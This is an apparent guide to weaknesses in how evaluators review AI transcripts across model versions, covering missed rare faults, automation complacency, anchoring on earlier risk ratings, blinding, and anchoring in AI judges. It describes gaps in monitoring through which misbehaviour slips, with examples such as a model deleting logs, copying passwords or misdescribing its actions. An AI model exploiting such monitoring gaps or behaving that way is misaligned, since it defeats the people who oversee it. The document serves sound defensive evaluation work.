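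Demanding more evidence of rare events is usually sensible. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer but probably hasn't. This holds only if misses and false alarms do about equal harm. Suppose missing a bad transcript does as much harm as 99 unnecessary second looks. A reader should then flag any transcript with at least a 1% chance of being bad, however rare bad ones are. Few people would do this without being told to explicitly, because 99 of every 100 transcripts at that threshold would be harmless.

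The prevalence effect also distorts comparisons between successive models. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts and a new one in 200 of 10,000. Suppose also that readers miss 19% of the old model's bad transcripts and 31% of the new one's, the miss rates Fleck and Mitroff found at those frequencies without corrections. The readers will report 810 bad transcripts from the old model and 138 from the new one, so a fivefold improvement will look nearly sixfold.

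Standards can also drift the other way. David Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who classified items one at a time without feedback widened a category as clear examples became rarer. When blue dots grew scarce, participants began to call purple dots blue. According to Caruso and colleagues, feedback was the deciding factor in several later experiments. People who learned after each item whether they were right became stricter about rare targets, while people who didn't stayed the same or became more lenient. Chatbot Arena's voters, who grew harsher towards unchanged models, may have widened their idea of a bad answer in the same way.

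Transcript readers could become stricter or more lenient over time, since misbehaviour is often a matter of degree. A team can check for this by keeping a few dozen borderline transcripts with agreed verdicts and having readers judge some of them again for each new model.

### Overlooking what nobody asked about

People looking for one kind of problem can miss another. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small, round and white. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into five consecutive slices of one set of scans. Only four radiologists reported it, and eye tracking showed that most of the others had looked straight at it. The gorilla was large, dark and irregular, so radiologists looking for something small and white had little reason to notice it.

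A transcript reader with a checklist is in a similar position. If the reader is checking whether the model lied about finishing its task, they may miss a line where the model copies a password. Reading more carefully for lies wouldn't help much. The team could instead have one person read a sample of transcripts with the checklist and another read the same sample without it, looking for anything strange. However, a gorilla in a scan is much odder than most model misbehaviour, and the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists miss real diseases they weren't asked to look for.

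Finding one problem can also make people less likely to report a second. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", after an early theory that searchers stopped looking because the first find satisfied them. Wolfe writes that this theory explains only some cases. In others, the first find uses up attention or draws it towards similar targets. Readers should finish reading a transcript even after they have flagged it, especially if the first problem was minor.

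People are most likely to miss the rarest problems, even when they know to look for them. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage for 78 forbidden items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 27% of those 30 items when they appeared, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If transcript readers behave like the players, they will become good at spotting a model's common faults but remain poor at spotting one that appears once in a thousand runs.

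### Trusting a system that is usually right

Developers increasingly have software screen transcripts before people read them, but people pay less attention to work that a machine appears to be doing well.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh used a flight simulation to study how well people monitor automation. Participants steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that was supposed to detect engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse at noticing the system's failures than the other group. When monitoring the system was their only task, participants noticed the failures easily, whether or not its reliability varied.

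In a 2010 review of the later research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency towards automation affects experts as well as beginners, that practice alone doesn't cure it, and that it arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention. A person who audits the transcripts that an AI monitor has passed should therefore have set hours for the audit and no other work during them.

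People also defer to an AI system's answers while actively checking them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, that few participants could answer unaided. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up 82% confident in the model's answer when it was right and 69% confident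 when it was wrong.

Half of these participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not reliably improve overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. Offering a bonus made no significant difference.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each one. They gave a first opinion, read an answer by GPT-4 and then tried to verify it. Half of the freelancers also received the model's suggestions about what to check. The suggestions didn't help. Freelancers who received them scored 73%, compared with 74% for the rest. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful.

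Doing the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even in the part of the experiment that paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two beat all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

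Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, could reasonably explain this result, but the difficulty of the questions may also have contributed. Online searches may tend to mislead beginners on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, whatever they believed beforehand. Evaluators also know their subject better than these participants did, and most of their work isn't a choice between two answers.

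The nearest equivalent in a transcript is the model's own account of what it did. A reader who knows that the model is usually truthful may read "I removed some temporary files" and then look at the deletions with that explanation in mind. It would be safer to look at the commands and decide what they did before reading the explanation. Nobody has tested this order with transcripts. Recchia's freelancers recorded an opinion before they saw the AI's answer, and this did not protect them, but they had no evidence to base an opinion on at that point.

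### How transcripts differ from search displays

The criterion shift has appeared in searches for letters, tools, weapons and tumours. It probably affects transcript readers too, because they also encounter few problems, see long runs of harmless items, and seldom learn what they missed. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because a searcher in a laboratory judges a picture in seconds and knows what the target looks like, while a transcript can run to hundreds of steps and a command that is harmless in one context may be dangerous in another.

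People reading transcripts have some advantages over people checking pictures. They can search the text for words such as "password", go back to an earlier step or ask a colleague. Hasty key presses should also matter less when someone spends three minutes on each transcript than when they spend three seconds on each picture.

However, length makes evaluators more likely to miss a problem because they never looked at it. Eye-tracking research sorts the targets radiologists miss into those they never looked at, those they looked at only briefly, and those they studied and judged harmless. Wolfe reports signs that the first kind of miss is more common when radiologists scroll through a stack of images than when they look at a single one, perhaps because they overestimate how much they have covered. Transcript readers also scroll and could easily make the same mistake.

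The most important difference from cancer screening is that evaluators don't always need to find every case. A hospital that misses one cancer has failed a patient, but evaluators who find one example of a new fault can search for the rest. If readers miss 30% of bad transcripts, and each miss is independent, they have only a 0.2% chance of completely missing a fault that appears in five transcripts, compared with 30% for a fault that appears in one. Faults that appear only once or twice in testing are therefore the most likely to be missed entirely.

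### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Wolfe's laboratory tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, forcing people to slow down didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. The only method that worked was interrupting the search with bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right, though this also increased false alarms.

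Airport screeners responded similarly. As Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they searched five sets of images, and only the fourth contained many forbidden objects. They were better at detecting the objects in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where the objects were rare again. The study doesn't show whether the improvement would last for a whole shift.

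Evaluators could copy this by starting each session with 20 transcripts from earlier assessments, half of them bad, and seeing the correct verdict after judging each one. The extra false alarms would do less harm than in breast screening, where each one means more tests for a frightened patient, because checking a wrongly flagged transcript takes a colleague only a few minutes.

Feedback during the main reading needs more care. When nearly everything is harmless, readers who are told the result each time mostly learn that "harmless" was correct. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in experiments with this kind of feedback than in experiments with none. Feedback that concentrates on misses may have the opposite effect. When Melina Kunar and colleagues exaggerated how many cancers people had missed in a mammogram task, those people became too ready to report cancer. Evaluation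 teams shouldn't deceive their readers, but they can collect the problems readers actually missed and go through them together.

The evidence for second readers is stronger when they work separately. Kunar and colleagues reported in 2021 that double reading reduces misses when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases, the medical equivalent of planted faults, did not help detect more cancers than having two people read each image. Two people who search together may each rely on the other to be careful, so a second evaluator should not see the first one's verdict.

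If two readers each miss 30% of bad transcripts independently, together they miss only 9%. In practice, they will tend to miss the same subtle cases. Suppose 10 of 100 bad transcripts are too subtle for either reader to spot, and each reader independently misses 20 of the other 90. Together they then miss about 14, which is still only about half of the 30 that either would miss alone.

Reading 10,000 transcripts a second time takes another 500 hours, so most teams will have to read fewer. They can use software to pick out the most suspicious ones, which also makes problems more common in what people read. Suppose the software's 1,000 most suspicious transcripts include 80 of the 100 bad ones. The team adds 1,000 at random from the rest and shuffles the two groups so that readers can't tell them apart. About 4% of the mixture is bad. The comparison of plans below assumes that readers miss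 25% of bad transcripts at that frequency, which is a guess based on Fleck and Mitroff's figures.

| Plan | Readings | Bad transcripts found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads each of the 10,000 | 10,000 | 70 |
| One person reads each of the selected 2,000 | 2,000 | 62 |
| Two people independently read each of the selected 2,000 | 4,000 | 77 |
| Two people independently read each of the 10,000 | 20,000 | 91 |

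Reading the smaller sample twice finds more bad transcripts than reading everything once, with less than half the work. This advantage depends heavily on how many bad transcripts the software selects. If it selected only 40, two readers would find about 44 across the selection and the random sample. The team might notice the problem because the random sample would contain about seven bad transcripts instead of two. Only the random sample can turn up faults the software doesn't recognise, but 1,000 transcripts are too few to rule them out. If one reader who misses 25% of bad transcripts found none in the random sample, up to 36 could still remain among the 9,000 that the software passed over.

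Shorter sessions have a long history and less certain benefits. Mackworth's half-hour breaks worked for a task with brief signals. US airport screeners have also been limited to 30 minutes at the X-ray, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) wrote that the limit's origin was unclear and proposed a study of whether it was the right length. Breaks are easy to add, so an evaluation team might begin with sessions of 30 to 40 minutes and adjust them according to its own records. It shouldn't expect breaks to eliminate the prevalence effect, because a rested reader still knows that nearly every transcript is harmless.

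### Signs that attention is fading

People often speed up before they miss something. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, responses leading up to a miss were 231 milliseconds faster than those leading up to a detection. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people answered "absent" sooner and looked at fewer objects when targets were rare.

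For transcripts, the corresponding signs are less reading time per thousand words, fewer tool outputs opened, less scrolling back and fewer queries to colleagues. Any of these can also mean that the reader has become more efficient, since a person who has read 300 transcripts of the same task knows which parts are routine.

If a team shuffles transcripts before handing them out, those read at the end of a session should contain about as many problems as those read at the beginning. Suppose a reader flags 40 of the 1,000 transcripts read in the first half hour of many sessions, but only 20 of the 1,000 read after the first hour. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so the reader's attention or standard has probably changed. A colleague can then reread a sample of the late transcripts without knowing when the first person read them. If the colleague finds problems that the first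 reader missed or dismissed, the sessions are too long or the reader has started to demand too much evidence.

Teams should also shuffle the new model's transcripts together with those from a stored reference model. If readers go through all the reference model's transcripts first, they will be most tired, and most used to finding nothing, when they reach the model they are meant to judge.

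## Judging the new model without leaning on the last verdict

Two readers who flag the same transcripts can still disagree about how dangerous the model is. Turning flags, scores and expert opinions into a verdict takes judgment, and evaluators who have assessed earlier models in the series already have a verdict in mind. The closest evidence on how much that earlier verdict sways them comes from experiments with auditors, who check the same companies' accounts year after year, and from studies of radiologists, teachers and television judges.

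### How an irrelevant number changes an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman gave the standard demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, who said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

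The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the two estimates were 20 points apart, so about 36% of the difference carried over, even though everyone knew the starting numbers were random. An earlier risk rating is far better evidence than a random number, so evaluators have good reason to use it and may find it harder to notice when they rely on it too much.

Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring happens because people start from the number they are given and adjust too little. They found the same pattern when people produced the starting number themselves. Students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack later argued that asking whether the answer could be a high number such as 65 brings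 to mind facts that fit a high answer. People may also take the number as a hint from whoever is asking.

If the second explanation is right, evaluators should list reasons why the old verdict might not fit the new model. If the third is right, their managers should tell them that nobody wants the old verdict confirmed. Hiding the old number from evaluators until they have made their own judgement should help whichever of the three explanations is right.

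Expertise gives limited protection against anchoring. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave estate agents different asking prices for a house, then had them inspect and value it. About 41% of the difference in asking price carried over into the agents' valuations, not much less than among students. In 2006 Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. They gave about five months on average after rolling a total of 3, and about eight after rolling a 9. Evaluators have more evidence than these lawyers did, and usually more time, so the sizes of these effects don't apply to them directly.

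### Auditors and last year's ratings

Auditors are in a similar position to evaluators of successive models. They return to the same client, rate a list of risks and can consult last year's working papers, which record the earlier ratings and the reasons for them. Wright (1988), in *The impact of prior working papers on auditor evidential planning judgments*, examined how those papers affect the planning of new tests. Callahan Hill (2001), in *Planned audit hours*, lists Wright's study among several that indicate auditors tend to anchor on the previous year's plan.

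Tan (1995), in *Effects of Expectations, Prior Involvement, and Review Awareness on Memory*, treated an auditor's expectations and involvement in the earlier audit as separate influences. An AI evaluator can also have expectations without prior involvement. For example, a newcomer who reads the last system card learns what to expect but has no earlier verdict to defend.

The most detailed results come from Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*. They gave 111 junior auditors a fictional client with 19 risks to rate from 1 to 5. Eight risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. Half the auditors worked on a form that already contained last year's ratings and evidence, and half on a blank one. Everyone could open last year's papers in a separate file. The auditors' fictional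 firm also instructed some of them in each group to concentrate on whether each risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same, without worrying about the exact number, and explained why that mattered.

| Form | Changed risks right, out of 14 | Unchanged risks right, out of 5 | Total, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's ratings filled in | 7.4 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| Blank | 9.8 | 3.1 | 13.0 |
| Filled in, with the instruction | 9.3 | 4.5 | 13.7 |
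| Blank, with the instruction | 10.1 | 3.9 | 14.0 |

Without the instruction, auditors with pre-filled forms caught 53% of the changes, compared with 70% for those with blank forms. The difference is more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is large given that both groups had the same information. But for risks that had not changed, auditors with pre-filled forms were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% for those with blank forms. At those rates, pre-filled forms would give more correct ratings overall if fewer than about 62% of the risks had changed.

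Most results probably don't change much between two releases a few weeks apart. An evaluation team that copied its old ratings would therefore get most of them right, and would look good if judged by that count, but it would miss the risks that had changed, which are the ones a new assessment is supposed to find.

Auditors with blank forms changed ratings too often when nothing had happened, according to a summary of preliminary findings from USC Marshall, Bonner's business school. The instruction seems to have helped by getting them to start from last year's rating and ask what was different.

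Bonner and Majors suggest three reasons why people keep a rating already on the form. They may think the firm approves of it, expect to regret a wrong change more than a wrong failure to change, or want to avoid the effort of choosing. The experiment gave some support to the first and third. Auditors who thought it acceptable to stay with last year's rating when unsure did worst with the pre-filled form, and so did those who cared less about accuracy. The measures of regret showed no effect, perhaps because they also picked up worries about the length and quality of the audit.

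An earlier experiment, *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments* (Bonner, Majors and Ritter, 2018), found that auditors with pre-filled forms also worked faster. Warning them to be sceptical and not to rely merely on earlier audits did not help. The 2025 study's more specific instruction raised the pre-filled group's score from 7.4 to 9.3, leaving no statistically significant gap between the two kinds of form. However, the evidence that this instruction helps more with pre-filled forms than with blank ones is borderline, and these auditors had only 14 months' experience on average.

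Some results point the other way. When Callahan Hill asked auditors to plan an efficient audit, they budgeted significantly fewer hours than the previous year's audit had taken, even when that audit had found a serious error. They clearly weren't copying the earlier figure, but they may still have anchored on it, since auditors who had never seen it might have budgeted even fewer hours.

*Auditor Evidential Planning Judgments* (Wright and Mock, 1988) reviews two older experiments with mixed results. In one, auditors anchored on the sample size in the original plan but still planned larger samples when a client's internal controls got worse. In the other, auditors were reluctant to reduce their samples when controls improved but increased them substantially when controls got worse. If AI evaluators behaved like the auditors in the second experiment, they would be slower to revise an old verdict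 when a new model is better than when it is worse.

Auditors can also give too much weight to whatever they read last. *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing* describes an experiment in which 57 auditors revised their opinion of a client's controls after each of four pieces of evidence, two good and two bad. The later pieces counted for more in their judgement. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) reports that experience reduced this tendency. An evaluator may make both errors, starting too close to the last model's rating and then overreacting to the last transcript they read.

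### Earlier scans and earlier reports

Radiologists often have both a patient's earlier images and a colleague's report on them. The images usually help, because a shadow that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one. Antonius Roelofs and colleagues reported in 2007 that 12 radiologists judged screening mammograms better when they could compare them with the woman's previous ones.

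In a 2014 study of delayed diagnoses, Young Kim and Liem Mansfield classified 1,269 errors. They attributed about 6% to relying too much on an earlier report and another 5% or so to not consulting earlier examinations. All their cases were known errors, so the study can't show how often an earlier report led to the right answer.

A stored reference model's transcripts are evidence of how that model behaved, like the old scan, while the risk rating in its system card is someone's conclusion, like the old report. A team can give its scorers the old transcripts for comparison and withhold the old rating until they have finished scoring.

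### Scores that rise with the judge's experience

Anchoring keeps a new score close to the old one, whether the new model is better or worse. Experience with evaluating can also push scores steadily in one direction. Kieran O'Connor and Amar Cheema tested this in four studies in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (2018).

The first study covered 5,511 scores that the three regular judges of the television contest *Dancing with the Stars* gave over 20 seasons. Their average scores rose from season to season. University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time* reports that guest judges' scores showed no such rise, which makes it less likely that the dancing had simply improved. The second study covered 991 university course sections. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* reports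 that average grades rose from a B+ to an A− over about 20 offerings of a course by the same teacher. The rise was roughly 0.02 grade points each time, too little to notice from one term to the next.

The third study gives the best evidence about cause because the researchers controlled what people saw. They had 168 students rate ten short stories, one a day, in random order. Later stories tended to get higher ratings. The students noticed that rating had become easier but did not think they had become more generous. A fourth study, conducted online, linked the higher ratings to this growing ease, and O'Connor and Cheema concluded that people mistake the ease of judging for quality in what they are judging.

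An evaluator who finds a fifth assessment easy might similarly judge the model to be safer. But the participants were rating how good something was, and nobody has shown that ease lowers ratings of danger. Chatbot Arena's voters instead grew harsher towards unchanged models. Shuffling the items doesn't remove the drift, because judges gain experience whatever the order. O'Connor suggests warning judges about the drift and giving them an explicit standard, but the four studies tested neither remedy.

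Expert ratings may be too noisy to show a small drift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers did not know that one idea appeared in both rounds. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a 0-to-10 scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no real rise.

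Individual researchers were much less consistent than the average suggests. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's rating of the same idea would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. If risk ratings are as noisy, the team can conclude very little from a single evaluator going from 2 to 5 between models. With eight independent evaluators, the average would need to move by only about 1.6 points.

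### How much weight the last verdict deserves

Ignoring the old verdict completely would also be a mistake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people read short descriptions of men drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers. One description contained nothing relevant to either profession, yet people put the chance that the man was an engineer at 50%, whether they had heard that engineers made up 70% of the group or 30%. After reading a worthless description, they disregarded the useful information about the group. An evaluation team could make the same mistake by giving two ambiguous transcripts more weight than four careful assessments of nearly identical models.

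Mara, the evaluator in the earlier example, rated her company's fourth coding assistant at 2 out of 10. Suppose the evidence on the fifth, taken alone, points to 6, and her company delays any release that reaches 5. If she puts 40% of the weight on the old rating, her verdict is

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4,

and the model goes out. If the sixth version produces the same evidence, she starts from 4.4 and reaches 0.4 × 4.4 + 0.6 × 6 ≈ 5.4. The alarm comes one release late, after users have had the faulty version for perhaps a month. More generally, with weight w on the last verdict, her rating after n such releases is 6 − 4wⁿ.

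| Weight on the last verdict | First release | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | **5.0** | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 4.4 | **5.4** | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 4.0 | **5.0** | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | **5.0** |

Bold marks the release at which the alarm sounds. Whether the delay reflects bias depends on how much the old rating deserved to count. Suppose each round of testing gives a rating with a typical error of e points, and the true risk typically changes by c points from one model to the next. If errors and changes follow bell curves, the best weight on the old rating is

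w = e² / (2e² + c²).

With e = 1, Mara's 40% weight is correct if the risk typically changes by about 0.7 points. After a large jump in training, the risk might change by 3 points, so the right weight is 9% and the verdict is 5.6. The same two ratings can therefore justify releasing a small update and holding back a large one.

If changes between models were typically 0.7 points, an old and a new rating would differ by 4 or more points only about 1% of the time. A gap that large suggests that the model has changed more than the team assumed and that the old rating deserves less than 40% of the weight. A team that averages the two ratings without checking the gap would miss this.

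Even if 40% is right, 4.4 is only a best estimate. Under the same assumptions, there is a 22% chance that the true risk is above 5. A company that considers a 22% chance of a dangerous release too high shouldn't release this model, so its rule needs to account for uncertainty as well as the best estimate.

People can also count the old verdict twice. Suppose Mara's scorers know about the earlier 2 and have already lowered their 6 to 4.4. The committee, thinking 4.4 is fresh evidence, then gives the track record its 40% weight and arrives at 3.4. Each adjustment seems reasonable to the people making it. To avoid counting the history twice, the team needs one rating made without it, so that it can add the history once, openly.

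### Scoring first and opening the history afterwards

The procedure below combines advice from auditing with practices psychologists use to keep researchers from biasing an analysis towards the result they want. No published study has tested the full procedure on people who evaluate AI models.

Before anyone sees results, people who know the earlier models write down what they expect and what the team will do if those expectations are wrong. Kinney and Uecker, who found signs of anchoring in two kinds of audit work, pointed to the value of forming an expectation before looking at the client's figures. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for AI evaluations in which evaluators specify their methods and analysis and file the plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting the full data. They can depart from the plan if they explain why in the final report.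 A developer that can't publish its plan could deposit it with an outside evaluator.

Predictions need wide margins. Tversky and Kahneman describe studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but about 30% of the true values fell outside. People would produce such narrow ranges if they started from a best guess and moved too little away from it. Naming a value and asking for the chance of exceeding it seems to help. When people were given a 10% chance and chose values to match, the events happened 24% of the time. When others were given the values and judged the chances, their estimates averaged 34% and the events happened 26% of the time. Mara's team might therefore ask, "What is the chance that more than four transcripts contain deleted logs?"

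If the team is large enough, different people do the scoring. They receive transcripts from the new model and the reference model, mixed together and without names, dates or earlier ratings. They use a blank form and a written scale with an example for each level, which also serves as the explicit standard O'Connor recommends. Each scorer works alone and records a rating, a range and the main reasons. Someone then locks the records.

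The team waits until then to open the history. It writes a second verdict next to the first and explains any difference. The record for Mara's company might look like this.

| When | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Before testing | 10% chance of more than four transcripts with deleted logs. A blind rating of 5 or more triggers another week of tests |
| After blind scoring | Rating 6, range 4 to 8. Five transcripts with deleted logs |
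| After opening the history | Rating 5.6. The old 2 gets 9% weight because training changed a great deal and nobody had seen these deletions before |

The first rule uses the blind rating so that earlier models' records can't cancel an alarm before anyone investigates it. Some alarms will be false. If the scorers' average has a typical error of one point, a model whose true risk is 4 will be rated 5 or higher about 16% of the time. An alarm that might be false still justifies another week of tests, but not cancelling the release straight away.

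If the team lowers the rating, it should give a reason about the new model that a colleague can check, such as "The deletions came from a tool that users won't have." "We have never seen serious trouble in this lineage" is a reason to give the old rating some weight, which the team has already done, so using it again to lower the new rating would count the same evidence twice.

The people who choose the tests need a similar precaution, since blind scoring comes too late to add missing tests. Before they open the previous test suite, they can list the dangers they would test for in an unfamiliar model, though this won't necessarily make them inventive. Fay, Jenkins and Popova (2015), in *Effects of awareness of prior-year testing strategies and engagement risk*, gave 64 practising auditors a fraud-testing task. Those who knew last year's tests anchored on them, and those who didn't fell back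 on standard procedures. Unless someone also has time to explore, hiding the old suite just moves evaluators from repeating old tests to running standard ones.

### When scorers recognise the model

Removing a model's name often isn't enough to hide its identity. In 2025, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell, about 97% of the time, which of five companies' chatbots had written a text. Successive models from one developer are probably harder to tell apart, but people who have read hundreds of transcripts may recognise a model by its recurring phrases, its layout or the way it apologises. A large gain in ability will also reveal the new model, because the old one could not have finished the task.

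A team could have software rewrite every transcript in a neutral style. This is reasonable when scorers are judging what a model did with files and passwords, but it would ruin a test for flattery because the wording is the evidence.

Red teaming is even harder to blind, since the testers talk to the model for hours. The team can give them the old and new models under code names in random order, which at least stops them from forming an opinion before the first session. Partial blinding may be worthwhile. Claire Le Goues and colleagues asked reviewers at three software conferences in 2016 to guess who had written anonymous papers. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess, although many reviewers worked in the same small fields as the authors.

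After scoring, the team should ask the scorers which model they think produced each transcript. If half come from each model, a scorer who gets 60 out of 100 right has probably recognised something, since random guessing would produce a result that good only about 3% of the time. Scorers may guess "new" because a transcript looked bad, so higher scores on transcripts they thought came from the old model would not necessarily show that they were easier on it.

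The team can run a cleaner check by copying the design of the auditing experiments. It gives all its scorers the same transcripts but tells only a randomly chosen half how the previous model was rated. If that rating was 2, and the scorers who know it average 4.5 while the others average 6, the old rating has lowered the first group's average by 1.5 points. The team can then judge whether the old rating deserved that much weight. With only four or five scorers in each group, the team would detect only a large effect, so it may need to combine results from several releases.

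Blinding also removes knowledge that evaluators sometimes need, such as how a model normally sounds. Under this procedure, the testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update could still have contributed when the team opened the history, and the team could have considered their unease alongside a blind rating instead of choosing between the two. Earlier scores can also sway AI judges, but it is much easier to hide a score from software than to make a person forget one.

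### Signs of anchoring in a published assessment

The clearest sign that evaluators are leaning on the last verdict is a conclusion based only on the new model's similarity to the previous one. Readers can cross out every comparison with an earlier model and see whether the remaining text still supports the verdict. Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold partly passes this test, because the model's weak original ideas would be evidence for that conclusion even if no earlier model existed. Anthropic's conclusion about automated research relies on the reasons it gave for Mythos 5, so readers have to go back to the earlier card and check whether those reasons still apply.

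An unchanged verdict is weak evidence of anchoring, since successive models are often alike. It is more suspicious when the underlying scores have changed a lot. A reader can compare the last three model cards, noting each score that rose and each reason the developer gave for discounting it. If the developer explains away nearly every unwelcome change but accepts the welcome ones without comment, the old verdict is probably influencing the new one too much.

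It is also a bad sign when decision rules appear only after the results, or when the card includes ratings from experts who assessed the previous model without saying whether they knew which model they were rating. The same biologists rated both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. To judge what their scores add, a reader would need to know whether they could see their old ratings, whether they could tell the models apart, and what they wrote down before they compared notes.

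## Using AI models as judges across versions

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's output. The evaluator's software sends it instructions, a rubric (a list of criteria with a scale) and one or two transcripts. The judge returns a number, a label such as "unsafe", or its choice of the better transcript. It doesn't get tired, and in a new conversation it normally has no record of its earlier scores. Replacing people with AI judges may therefore reduce anchoring, but it doesn't necessarily remove it.

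An AI judge can assess each version without being anchored by earlier verdicts only if those verdicts stay out of what it reads. If a team scores many transcripts in one long conversation, the judge can see its earlier scores when it reaches the next transcript. Software that tracks revisions may attach the last score or label to the new version. A team may also supply an earlier report as background. In one risk report, Anthropic summarized its assessment as "Very low, but higher than for previous models", and a judge that reads this before a transcript has already seen what people concluded.

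Some developers deliberately give the judge earlier scores. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes giving the judge one scored example from the same category to help it use the scale consistently. A judge's training data may also include old system cards, which the team can't remove, though nobody appears to have measured whether this affects its scores.

### What a low earlier score does

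Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed experiment in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They used 20 fixed texts of competent but unexceptional quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight judge models scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

Each judge saw the text under three conditions: with no history, with a note that it was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it contained no information about the text, but the prompt presented it as genuine. They ran every combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave usable scores.

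Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the full history than when they saw none.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
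| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The two increases in acceptance and the score change for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. The effect was much weaker for code review than for the other kinds of text.

The judges may have been reacting to signs of past failure as well as to the earlier score itself. Every earlier score was below the acceptance threshold, and the attempt number also suggested that the text had failed before. GPT-4.1's average score for one story fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, with almost no difference between an earlier score of 1 and one of 3.9. For one summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. A team that deletes the old score but leaves "third attempt" in the record may therefore remove only part of the effect.

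Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summary, again with GPT-4.1. Without either remedy, the history lowered the score by 0.43 points. The drop grew to 0.63 when they told the judge to reason through each criterion first, and it was 0.46 when they warned the judge to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the result, but including an earlier score still lowered it. This test used only one judge and one text, so other judges may respond differently.

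A separate experiment used 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had already labelled each one correctly. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them, and GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when shown it. Seeing the old label thus reduced corrections by 48%. For the other 219 items, which the older model had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on 17 (about 10%) of the 167 items it had labelled correctly without it.

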